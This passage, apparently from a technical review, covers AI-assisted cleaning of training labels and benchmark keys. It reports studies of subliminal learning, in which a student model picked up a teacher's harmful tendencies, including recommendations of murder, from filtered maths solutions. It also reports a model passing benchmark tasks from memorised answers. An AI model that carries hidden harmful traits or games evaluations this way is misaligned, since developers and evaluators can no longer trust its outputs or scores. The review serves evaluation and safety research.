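*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a simpler rule, which drops any question that a strong model fails in all 16 attempts. The team found that such failures often came from wrong labels. However, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so the rule also removes many sound problems that the model occasionally solves.

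How much useful training signal a filter removes depends on how strictly it defines a hopeless problem. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used 1,023 mathematics problems and five training runs that differed only in their random seed. Removing the 218 problems flagged as hopeless in all five runs would lose 5.0% of the useful signal, meaning attempts at problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Removing the 404 flagged in at least one run would lose 27.6%. The loss would grow more than fivefold while the number of problems removed less than doubled, because the model never solved most of the 218 and so could not learn from them anyway.

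A made-up training set shows the trade-off between dropping and rewriting. It has 8,000 easy problems and 2,000 hard ones, and 6% of the labels in each group are wrong. The cleaning model correctly answers 98% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, and its answers never match a wrong label.

| Treatment | Problems left | Hard problems left | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the labels alone | 10,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
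| Keep only problems where the model matches the label | 8,122 | 752 | 0 |
| Replace every label with the model's answer | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,360 |

Dropping removes every error here but also 60% of the sound hard problems, which a good model can learn the most from. Rewriting keeps all the problems but more than doubles the number of wrong labels, to 1,360, of which 1,200 are on hard problems. On the easy problems alone, rewriting would cut the errors from 480 to 160. A cleaning model can therefore improve one part of a training set while damaging another, and its overall accuracy doesn't show which parts improved or got worse.

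The two approaches can also be combined. Ye and colleagues rewrote a label only when Gemini's repeated answers agreed, and left out the 590 sampled training items (11%) where they disagreed. The team didn't train a third copy on only the items where the old and new labels agreed, so it is unclear whether dropping the disputed items would have worked as well as relabeling them.

Training can also give a doubtful label less weight instead of keeping it at full weight or discarding it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained on their own majority votes while a tool checked the answers. The tool's precision was only 25–39%. Using its results to give some votes more weight improved training in all 15 combinations of model and test, but using them to discard answers made training worse.

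### Habits that pass through correct answers

If a strong model writes out the solution as well as rewriting the final answer, a developer can train another model to imitate that text. This is called distillation, with the strong model as the teacher and the other as the student. Even if every final answer is right, the student may pick up the teacher's other habits, such as those that lead the teacher to prefer its students' answers when it acts as a judge.

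Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up some of another model's habits from training data that appears unrelated to them. In one experiment, they told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the continuations. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Copies trained on numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls showed no such change.

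*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the journal version of the work, reports another experiment that is closer to the cleaning of training data. The team trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This model then wrote step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. The team discarded every solution that had a wrong final answer or that another model judged harmful or misleading, 56% in total. Although the remaining solutions all had correct final answers, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 trained on them gave harmful responses, some recommending murder, to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for copies that learned from harmless teachers.

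In these experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, the starting point from which a developer makes different versions. A student with a different base did not reliably pick up the teacher's preference. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that the two share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for the simplest case, where the teacher has taken one small training step from a starting point it shares with the student. A small training step that brings the student closer to any of the teacher's outputs then never moves the student against the teacher's change, and almost always moves it partly in the same direction.

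Later studies found that a shared base makes the transfer much stronger but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small research models that let them vary the starting weights and the training data separately. They counted a student as affected if it named the target animal more readily than every comparison student did. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs passed this test, and the typical affected student became 35.3 percentage points more likely to name the animal. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% passed and the typical rise was 0.8 points, although the largest was 61.1.

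*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap between larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. The paper also notes that such preferences pass between model families more readily through ordinary text than through numbers. This matters for rewritten solutions because they are mostly ordinary text.

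The effect is also unreliable, and its cause is in dispute. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the basic method clearly worked for only one of four models and failed for more complex beliefs, such as the belief that AI is superior to humans. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also observed it after training all of the model's weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

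A cleaning model that supplies only final answers should pass on much less. The teachers in these experiments chose their numbers or wording freely, while a model giving the correct answer to a medical calculation has almost no choice. In reinforcement learning, the student also writes its own attempts and learns only whether they match. The risk is probably small, but none of these studies tested short reward labels, so it can't be ruled out. It should be smaller still in the MedCalc-Bench experiment, because Gemini wrote the labels and the student was a Qwen model. The greater concern is a developer using its largest model to rewrite full solutions for a smaller model from the same base.

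### Repeated relabelling

If each generation of models relabels the training data for the next, errors could build up. Researchers have studied a broader version of this problem, called model collapse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that later models gradually lost information about the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues soon showed that errors need not keep growing if each generation's output is added to the original data instead of replacing it.

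Keeping the original data does not fully solve the problem. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data can still do worse than one trained only on real data, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who think the mixture only delays collapse. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome also depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data, and how fast the training set grows. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that biased estimates speed up the decline. This is a concern for relabelling because a cleaning model's errors tend to lean in one direction.

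Relabelling differs from these experiments because the questions stay the same and many answers can be checked against something external, such as a published formula or a proof. But overwriting the old labels still resembles replacing the old data. A maintainer who keeps every version and records which answers came from people can at least undo a bad revision.

The risk is clearest when a model provides its own labels throughout training. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run, in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, adding outside labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the same number of problems were chosen at random.

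## What human reviewers catch that the cleaning model does not

When OpenAI audited the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, AI agents and software engineers reviewed the same tasks. The engineers found more faults than the agents did, and the gap was largest for tests too weak to reject a wrong solution.

### Two reviews of the same tasks

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Agents investigating the flags could run the tests and read nearby code, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one a programmer could fill by following the project's conventions. A researcher then made the final decision. In a separate human review, five engineers judged each flagged task from the description, the tests and the reference fix before reading the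 pipeline's analysis.

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose main fault was weak tests | About 30 (4.1%) | About 69 (9.4%) |

The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often chose several categories for one task. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, so they seem mostly to have added faults to the agents' list rather than disputed it. Weak tests could explain most of the difference in the totals, but the engineers may also have chosen a different main fault for tasks that the agents had already called broken.

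Neither group gave the other 445 tasks this deeper review. OpenAI therefore counted all of them as sound when it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. If one in ten of those 445 were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%.

In a later audit, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks in the benchmark for a corrected release and repaired or removed 480 of them. The main fault was in the grading program or the computing environment for 247 of these, and in the instructions or tests for 212. Those 212 tasks make up 29% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two audits used different categories.

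The later audit also shows that an unflagged task can still be faulty. Two agent-based audits flagged 200 tasks, and engineers decided whether each flag was right. A final pass over the whole set found 94 more tasks whose tests enforced something the instructions left out, such as an exact value or the order of a list. At least 77 of these had no flag from either audit.

### Why weak tests are easy to miss

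In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the tests for a new cache check only how it handles errors. Dan and colleagues point out that a patch would pass even if its storage function did nothing and its retrieval function always returned "false". Because such a patch would be scored as a success, an auditor who began with the failed attempts would have no reason to look at the task.

OpenAI's pipeline relied partly on records of failed attempts, which may be why it found fewer weak tests. The engineers compared the tests with the description, so they could notice a requirement with no test even if every model had passed. But they reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they too could easily have missed a task whose only fault was a weak test.

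A wrong solution that passes a test is enough to prove that the test is too weak. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) note in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that it is harder to prove a test is too strict. Failures draw attention to such a test, but a failed patch may simply be wrong, so someone has to decide whether the patch does what the description asks.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) searches for weak tests without waiting for a failure. A model writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, or about 20%.

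The new tests also needed human review. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on behaviour specific to the reference patch. Those tests could have rejected correct solutions, so the team revised or removed them. The count of rejected patches still depends on the revised tests being correct.

Repairing SWE-Bench Pro did not solve the problem of weak tests either. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks with weak tests and repaired one. They then confirmed that the reference patch passes every remaining task and an empty patch fails every one. Neither check would detect a test that accepts a half-finished patch. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the new version, which is good evidence that the tasks are solvable but little evidence of how many wrong patches the tests would accept.

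### Human review missed faults in SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers review the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it later replaced with SWE-Bench Pro. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks reviewed. The developers rated how clear the description was and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. They had no rating for tests that a wrong solution could pass, and could only report these in a free-form box for other problems.

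Epoch AI estimated that only 5–10% of the remaining tasks were flawed, largely because three people had assessed each one. But in February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found that at least 59.4% were flawed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 are perfect.

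In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. A working solution that gives the function another name fails with an import error. Developers in 2024 could have noticed this by reading the tests, but such faults are easier to see when a good alternative solution fails. The best agents at the time solved only about 20% of the original benchmark, so reviewers had few good alternatives to compare. Dan and colleagues had much stronger agents, and their review of failed attempts flagged 39 tasks that an agent had missed when comparing the instructions, tests and reference patch.

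OpenAI also retired the benchmark because models had seen the answers during training. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the human-written fix or specific details of the description for some tasks. A model that remembers the answer can pass a faulty test, which hides the fault from an auditor who looks only at failures. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

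Models can now find many of the overly strict tests that the 2024 reviewers missed. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged the tests too strict. This method flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests earlier human audits had found too strict, and 4% of those known to be fine. It also flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%.

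To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. On the flagged tasks, 61% of them passed. But looser tests also accept more wrong patches. When the model had to loosen the tests for unflagged tasks too, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. The difference suggests that many of the flags are right, but not that 61% of the failed patches on flagged tasks were correct.

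### How often experts side with the model

*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often experts agree with a strong model when it disputes a label. The study used CT-RATE, a public collection of chest scans and radiologists' written reports, in which each report has 18 labels that record findings such as emphysema. GPT-5.4 produced new labels from the text of 24,434 reports, and these matched the old labels 96.4% of the time. The match rate was lowest for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), at 79.4%, partly because some reports labeled positive for it seemed to mention only small lymph nodes that were not enlarged.

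Two radiologists compared samples of the disputed labels with the reports. They sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 disputes about lymphadenopathy and 72 of 97 about the other findings. These totals leave out four disputes in which they accepted both labels.

The model was usually right, but replacing the old labels without review would still have introduced many errors. The two sets of labels differed in about 15,900 places. If the samples are typical, using GPT-5.4's label in every dispute would correct about 12,400 labels and make about 3,100 correct ones wrong. Most of the new errors would involve findings other than lymphadenopathy. For those findings, the radiologists rejected about a quarter of the model's labels.

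The model's advantage looks much smaller on a random sample, because most labels are not in dispute. When the radiologists labelled 100 randomly chosen reports, the old labels were right 97.6% of the time and GPT-5.4's 98.4%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The radiologists checked labels against the written reports, not the scans, so none of these figures would reveal a finding that a report missed. Yamagishi and colleagues don't mention hiding which label came from the model when the radiologists judged the disputes.

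### Sending reviewers to the likely errors

Experts can save time by starting with the items that a model considers doubtful. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) tested this on two collections of English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal language that programs can reason with. Two researchers trained in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and found wrong formulas in about 42% of each sample.

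A model then judged each original formula as right, wrong or uncertain, and rewrote those it judged wrong or uncertain. A reviewer would start with malformed outputs, then move to the uncertain cases, those judged wrong and finally those judged right. With Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, 90% of the formulas were correct after a review of about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. A person correcting the original formulas in random order would have to review about 76% of either collection to reach 90%.

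Much of this improvement came from rewrites that no person had checked. Reviewing five of the 100 MALLS items can correct at most five errors, which would raise accuracy from 58% to 63%, so the other 27 points must have come from the model's rewrites. On FOLIO, the reviewer could account for at most 20 of the 32.5 points gained. The study used a simulated reviewer that corrected every wrong formula it saw. A real reviewer would miss some, particularly if the model's rewrite looked convincing.

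The formulas that the model judged right came last, so a reviewer who stopped at 20% would never reach them. They made up about half of each collection, and more than 97% of them were correct. In FOLIO, at most about four were wrong. This group could contain many more errors in a collection where the model makes more of the same mistakes as the original authors. Brunello and colleagues advise checking the model's verdicts on a small sample before using the method on a new dataset.

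### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who reads the cleaning model's answer first may accept a mistake they would not have made alone. In the made-up benchmark of 1,000 questions, most of the cleaning model's unfair advantage came from reviewers accepting such mistakes.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how seeing an AI's suggestions affected the choices of 410 paid annotators. They labelled excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. In the main experiment, annotators who worked without help chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions first chose 81–87% of them, depending on how they were displayed. Telling annotators that the suggestions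 came from AI did not remove the effect.

Using the assisted labels as ground truth made GPT-4 look much better, raising its F1 score from 0.47 with the unassisted labels to 0.79. Annotators also took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66–79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without them, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were.

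Choosing a theme is partly interpretive, so the experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse. Schroeder and colleagues also note that specialists might defer less than crowd workers. But a study of mammograms suggests expertise gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

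Cleaning models usually give reasons for their flags, but the evidence on whether reasons help reviewers is mixed. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether or not it was right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw only the model's answer avoided 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its explanation avoided 47.5%.

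Anchoring also makes agreement between reviewers less informative. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels and with one another. Schroeder and colleagues likewise found that the share of GPT-4's themes chosen by all five annotators rose from 8% to 38% when its suggestions were already highlighted on the screen. A maintainer who reports high agreement among experts should also say whether they had all read the same argument first.

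### Blind review and its cost

In blind review, the expert answers before seeing what the model proposed, as the physicians who checked MedCalc-Bench did. This helps in interpreting scores. For example, correcting the formulas in FOLIO raised accuracy by 23 points for Gemma, which was also used for cleaning, and by 11 and 13 points for the two other models tested. The two researchers made the corrections without seeing any of the models' outputs, so deference to Gemma can't explain its larger gain.

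The disadvantage of blind review is that the reviewer has to do the whole task and may overlook something the model found. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 texts with attributes of the speaker. An expert later reviewed a subset chosen mainly from texts where the model and the annotators disagreed. In that subset, the annotators' labels were usually right, but for most attributes they had missed many cases, often about half. They would probably have missed a smaller share in a random sample, but the result shows that a model can help find cases that people miss.

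Reviewers can get both benefits by answering first and then reading the model's output. The *WhoSaidIt* team used this order, as did OpenAI's engineers on SWE-Bench Pro. If the maintainer stores each reviewer's initial and final answers, they can also count how often reviewers moved towards the model, and another expert can check whether those changes were improvements.

For repaired programming tasks, Dan and colleagues used a more demanding form of blind review. After one engineer edited the instructions in response to a flag, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check can reveal that the instructions are still incomplete, but not that a test is weak, because a competent engineer's solution would pass a weak test too.

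The project's engineers spent 404 hours on its 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. At that rate, reviewing all 731 would take almost 1,500 hours. Having five engineers review every task, as OpenAI did for the flagged ones, would require 3,655 reviews instead of 1,430. Maintainers therefore have a strong incentive to show reviewers the model's answer and have them only approve or reject it.

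*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) proposes testing whether human reviewers are paying attention by inserting known errors into the model's output and rewarding reviewers who find them. The share of planted errors they miss measures how often they approve a wrong answer, provided that the planted errors are as plausible as the model's own.

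## Measuring and correcting the errors that remain

Planted errors show how careful the reviewers are, but not how many real errors remain in the cleaned key. To estimate that, a maintainer can draw a random sample of all the items, flagged or not, and have experts work out the answers without seeing the key. This can catch errors that the cleaning model shares with the old key, which a review of disputed items misses.

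### What a random sample can establish

If the experts check 40 random items and find no errors, the key could still have an error rate of about 7%. When a share e of all the items has errors, the chance that a sample of 40 has none is (1 − e)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when e is 7.2%. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n items has no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. At that confidence level, ruling out an error rate above 5% takes 59 error-free items, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299.

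The rule assumes that the items are independent draws. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) reports no errors in 178 claims made by an AI code-review system, which would give an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate. Kwon did not treat that figure as a limit, partly because the claims came from repeated runs on only eight test cases. A maintainer of MedCalc-Bench would have the same problem after picking two calculators and checking 20 items from each. If one faulty script affects every item for a calculator, that sample is closer to two observations than to 40. Drawing the 40 items from the whole benchmark avoids this.

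The experts also have to notice the errors. If they catch only half of them, a sample of 40 with no reported errors is compatible with an error rate of about 14%. FrontierMath's second reviewers, for instance, probably missed most of the errors in their random sample.

A random sample of the unflagged items can also show how many errors the flagging missed. Suppose a cleaning model flags 100 of 1,000 items and experts confirm that 60 of these are faulty. The experts then check a random 100 of the 900 unflagged items and find no faults. If the fault rate among the unflagged items were at its upper limit of 3%, 27 faulty items would remain, so recall is probably at least 60/87, or 69%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly recommends using a model's scores to organise a simple human sample and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

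### Correcting for a judge with known error rates

Many evaluations have a model judge each answer as right or wrong. If experts have measured how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a formula can correct the score. The judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The score it reports combines the right answers it accepts with the wrong ones it lets through:

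observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected score is (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.65/0.80, or 81.25%. If 8,125 of 10,000 answers are right, the judge accepts 7,719 of them and 281 of the 1,875 wrong ones, for a total of 8,000, which matches the 80% acceptance rate.

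The correction is small here only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Lee and colleagues point out that raw scores generally run too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. With this judge, they are too high for models whose true score is below 75% and too low for those above it. A model with a true score of 50% would get 55%, and one with a true score of 95% would get 91%. Raw scores therefore make models look more alike than they are, shrinking the true gap of 45 points to 36.

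The corrected score is also less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. With the denominator written as J, the approximate variance of the corrected score is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate over n answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ right answers, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ wrong answers. J also determines how fast a model learns from a faulty checker. When J is near 0, the judge's verdicts give almost no information about which answers are right, and dividing by J² makes the uncertainty very large.

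If experts measured the error rates in the example on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95% range around 81.25% would extend about 4.6 points either way, even if the judge marked an unlimited number of answers. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had only 48 expert-checked rows for each condition it compared, and concluded that these were too few for a precise corrected result.

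### When the error rates differ between models

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every model saves labour, but it can make a comparison worse. In the made-up benchmark of 1,000 questions, where reviewers accepted some of the cleaning model's mistakes, the new key is the judge, and its error rates differ between models. It marks as correct all 900 of the cleaning model's right answers and 30 of its 100 wrong ones, so for that model the key's sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 70%. For the unrelated model, they are 97% and 99%.

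If the maintainer measures the rates on the unrelated model's answers and applies them to both models, the unrelated model's score rises from 87.4% to 90%, which is correct. The cleaning model's true accuracy is also 90%, but its score rises from 93.0% to 95.8%, so the correction increases its error from 3 to 5.8 percentage points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and treated the benchmark's answer key as the truth. Gemma was 4.8 points better by the answer key, but 12.7 and 11.5 points worse by the raw marks of two model judges. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened those deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The ranges around the corrected figures excluded zero, so a reader would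 have been confident that the worse model was better.

The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the range for the difference, −64 to +53 points, was then too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model before trusting a shared correction. But similar values of J do not guarantee a good result. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their J values looked compatible, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind.

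Researchers often lack labels for every group, so they have to assume that error rates measured on some groups apply to the others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. On an expert-checked set of pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, and the team applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The expert-checked set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, and the paper calls the assumption that the rates apply to such pairs "plausible but untested". *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets error rates vary between groups of outputs, but it helps only if the maintainer can identify groups whose rates differ.

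Another approach is to correct the judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helps only when the ground truth does not share the preference. On a dataset whose reference rankings came from GPT-4, correcting for length lowered the method's recall of the two best answers from 0.58 to 0.52. Because a model produced the rankings, we can't tell from this experiment whether longer answers were better or GPT-4 just preferred them.

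### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's average error on the evaluated model's own answers. The judge marks a large set of answers, and experts mark a small random sample from the same test. The estimate is

average judge's mark over the large set + average (expert's mark − judge's mark) over the sample

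where a mark is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Suppose a judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 80% of them. Experts mark 100 others, drawn at random from the same test. They accept six that the judge rejected and reject two that it accepted, so their marks are higher by (6 − 2)/100, or four points on average. The estimate is 84%.

Its 95% range is about 5.5 points either way, compared with 7.2 points for the experts' 100 marks alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 168 expert marks.

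A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's contribution a weight, λ:

average expert's mark on the sample + λ × (average judge's mark over the large set − average judge's mark on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the experts'. In the example, it is about 0.67, which makes the estimate from 100 expert marks as precise as one from about 216 expert marks without the judge.

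This method does not assume that the judge treats every model alike, but it needs expert marks for each model, and the marked sample must resemble the full test. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can become biased if the sample and the full test contain different mixes of right and wrong answers, whereas Rogan and Gladen's formula remains valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. On the biology questions, PPI++ was the best of the methods Fiedler tried, though still a poor substitute for a better judge. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8.

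Using a key made up of short answers reduces the work experts have to do. Once they have established the right answers to a random sample of questions, a program can score every model on those questions with both the experts' answers and the cleaned key. On the made-up benchmark, the correction would on average lower the cleaning model's score by three points and raise the unrelated model's by 2.6, bringing both to 90%. But a sample of 100 questions would include only about three of the key's 30 wrong answers, and could easily include one or six by chance. Correcting a gap of a few points reliably would take several hundred questions.

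### Why a judge at the frontier saves so little

A good judge reduces the number of expert marks needed, but only by a limited amount. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no unbiased method can gain more from the judge's marks than it would from doubling the number of expert marks, however many answers the judge marks.

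The proof assumes that every mark is either right or wrong, that experts mark a uniformly random sample, and that nobody knows the judge's error rates in advance. It also assumes that the judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are.

The first step uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate. It shows that the number of expert marks can grow in effect by a factor of at most

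1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. The square, ρ², is the share of the variation in the experts' marks that the judge's marks can account for. The second step shows that ρ² is at most one half under these assumptions, which makes the factor at most two.

For example, suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge's marks are also right 95% of the time. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 50 wrong answers but also 50 right ones. We can then be sure about the 900 answers it accepted, but each of the 100 it rejected is as likely to be right as wrong, because the model makes so few errors that the judge makes just as many. The experts' marks have a total variance of 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 47.5, and the rejected answers leave 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 of it unexplained. That is 53% of the total, so ρ² is 0.47 and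 the factor is 1.9.

The limit is even lower if the evaluated model correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. For such a model, the limit is 1.125 when each question has two options. The judge's raw scores would also rank such models in reverse order, because each extra question a better model gets right is another disagreement with the judge.

A judge stronger than the evaluated model can exceed this limit. If the judge's error rate is ε times the model's, it can reduce the number of expert marks needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. For example, a judge that mismarks 2% of answers could in principle reduce the number by a factor of up to 20 for a model that is wrong 20% of the time, but by at most a factor of two for a model that is wrong 2% of the time. A developer can therefore save a lot of expert work by using its largest model to evaluate smaller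 ones, but it has no stronger model to judge the largest one.

For a cleaned key, the accuracy of the final marks matters, not the accuracy of the cleaning model alone. In the made-up benchmark, the cleaning model and the unrelated model each get 10% of the questions wrong. After the reviewers' work, the key mismarks only 2.8% of the unrelated model's answers, so ε is 0.28. The maximum factor is then about seven, and the actual factor is about four. Part of this saving comes from work the expert reviewers have already done.

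Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible factor for real models. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers in place of human experts, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. These models are old, but the proof depends on the judge's accuracy relative to that of the model it evaluates, so the same limit applies to newer judges when they evaluate equally new models.

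The limit does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when the judge only has to spot a lost minus sign. Experts can also concentrate on subjects or items where the judge is unreliable instead of sampling uniformly. However, in tests that treated each MMLU subject separately, the factor rarely exceeded two. The maintainer can also get round the limit by assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for every model and reusing old expert marks. Fiedler's biology results show what can go wrong if that assumption is false.

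*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that when a model scores a benchmark, disagreement between possible judges adds an error that adding items cannot reduce. A narrow uncertainty range from a single judge can therefore be misleading, because another judge might have given a clearly different result.

### When the condition is rare

A small error rate in the labels can badly distort a score if the thing being labelled is rare. Suppose a model labels 10,000 radiology reports for a condition that 1% of patients have. It finds all 100 real cases but also labels 2% of the healthy patients as having the condition, which adds 198 false cases. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 real cases, so when measured against the model's labels, it would appear to find just 100 of 298 cases, or 34%, even though more than 98% of the labels are correct.

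Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, studied this effect in simulations with 10,000 cases. They varied the share of patients with the disease from 10% to 90%, and the labelling model's sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 100%. When 10% of patients had the disease and specificity was 90%, a perfect detector appeared to find about 53% of the cases. The abstract gives this result for a specificity of 95%, but the results section gives 90%, which matches the arithmetic. At 95%, the figure would be 69%.

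The simulations also included a detector with a true sensitivity of 95%, meaning it finds 95% of cases. When 10% of patients were ill and the labelling model's specificity was below 95%, every simulated result underestimated the detector's sensitivity. When 90% were ill, cases that the labelling model missed instead made the detector seem bad at recognising healthy patients.

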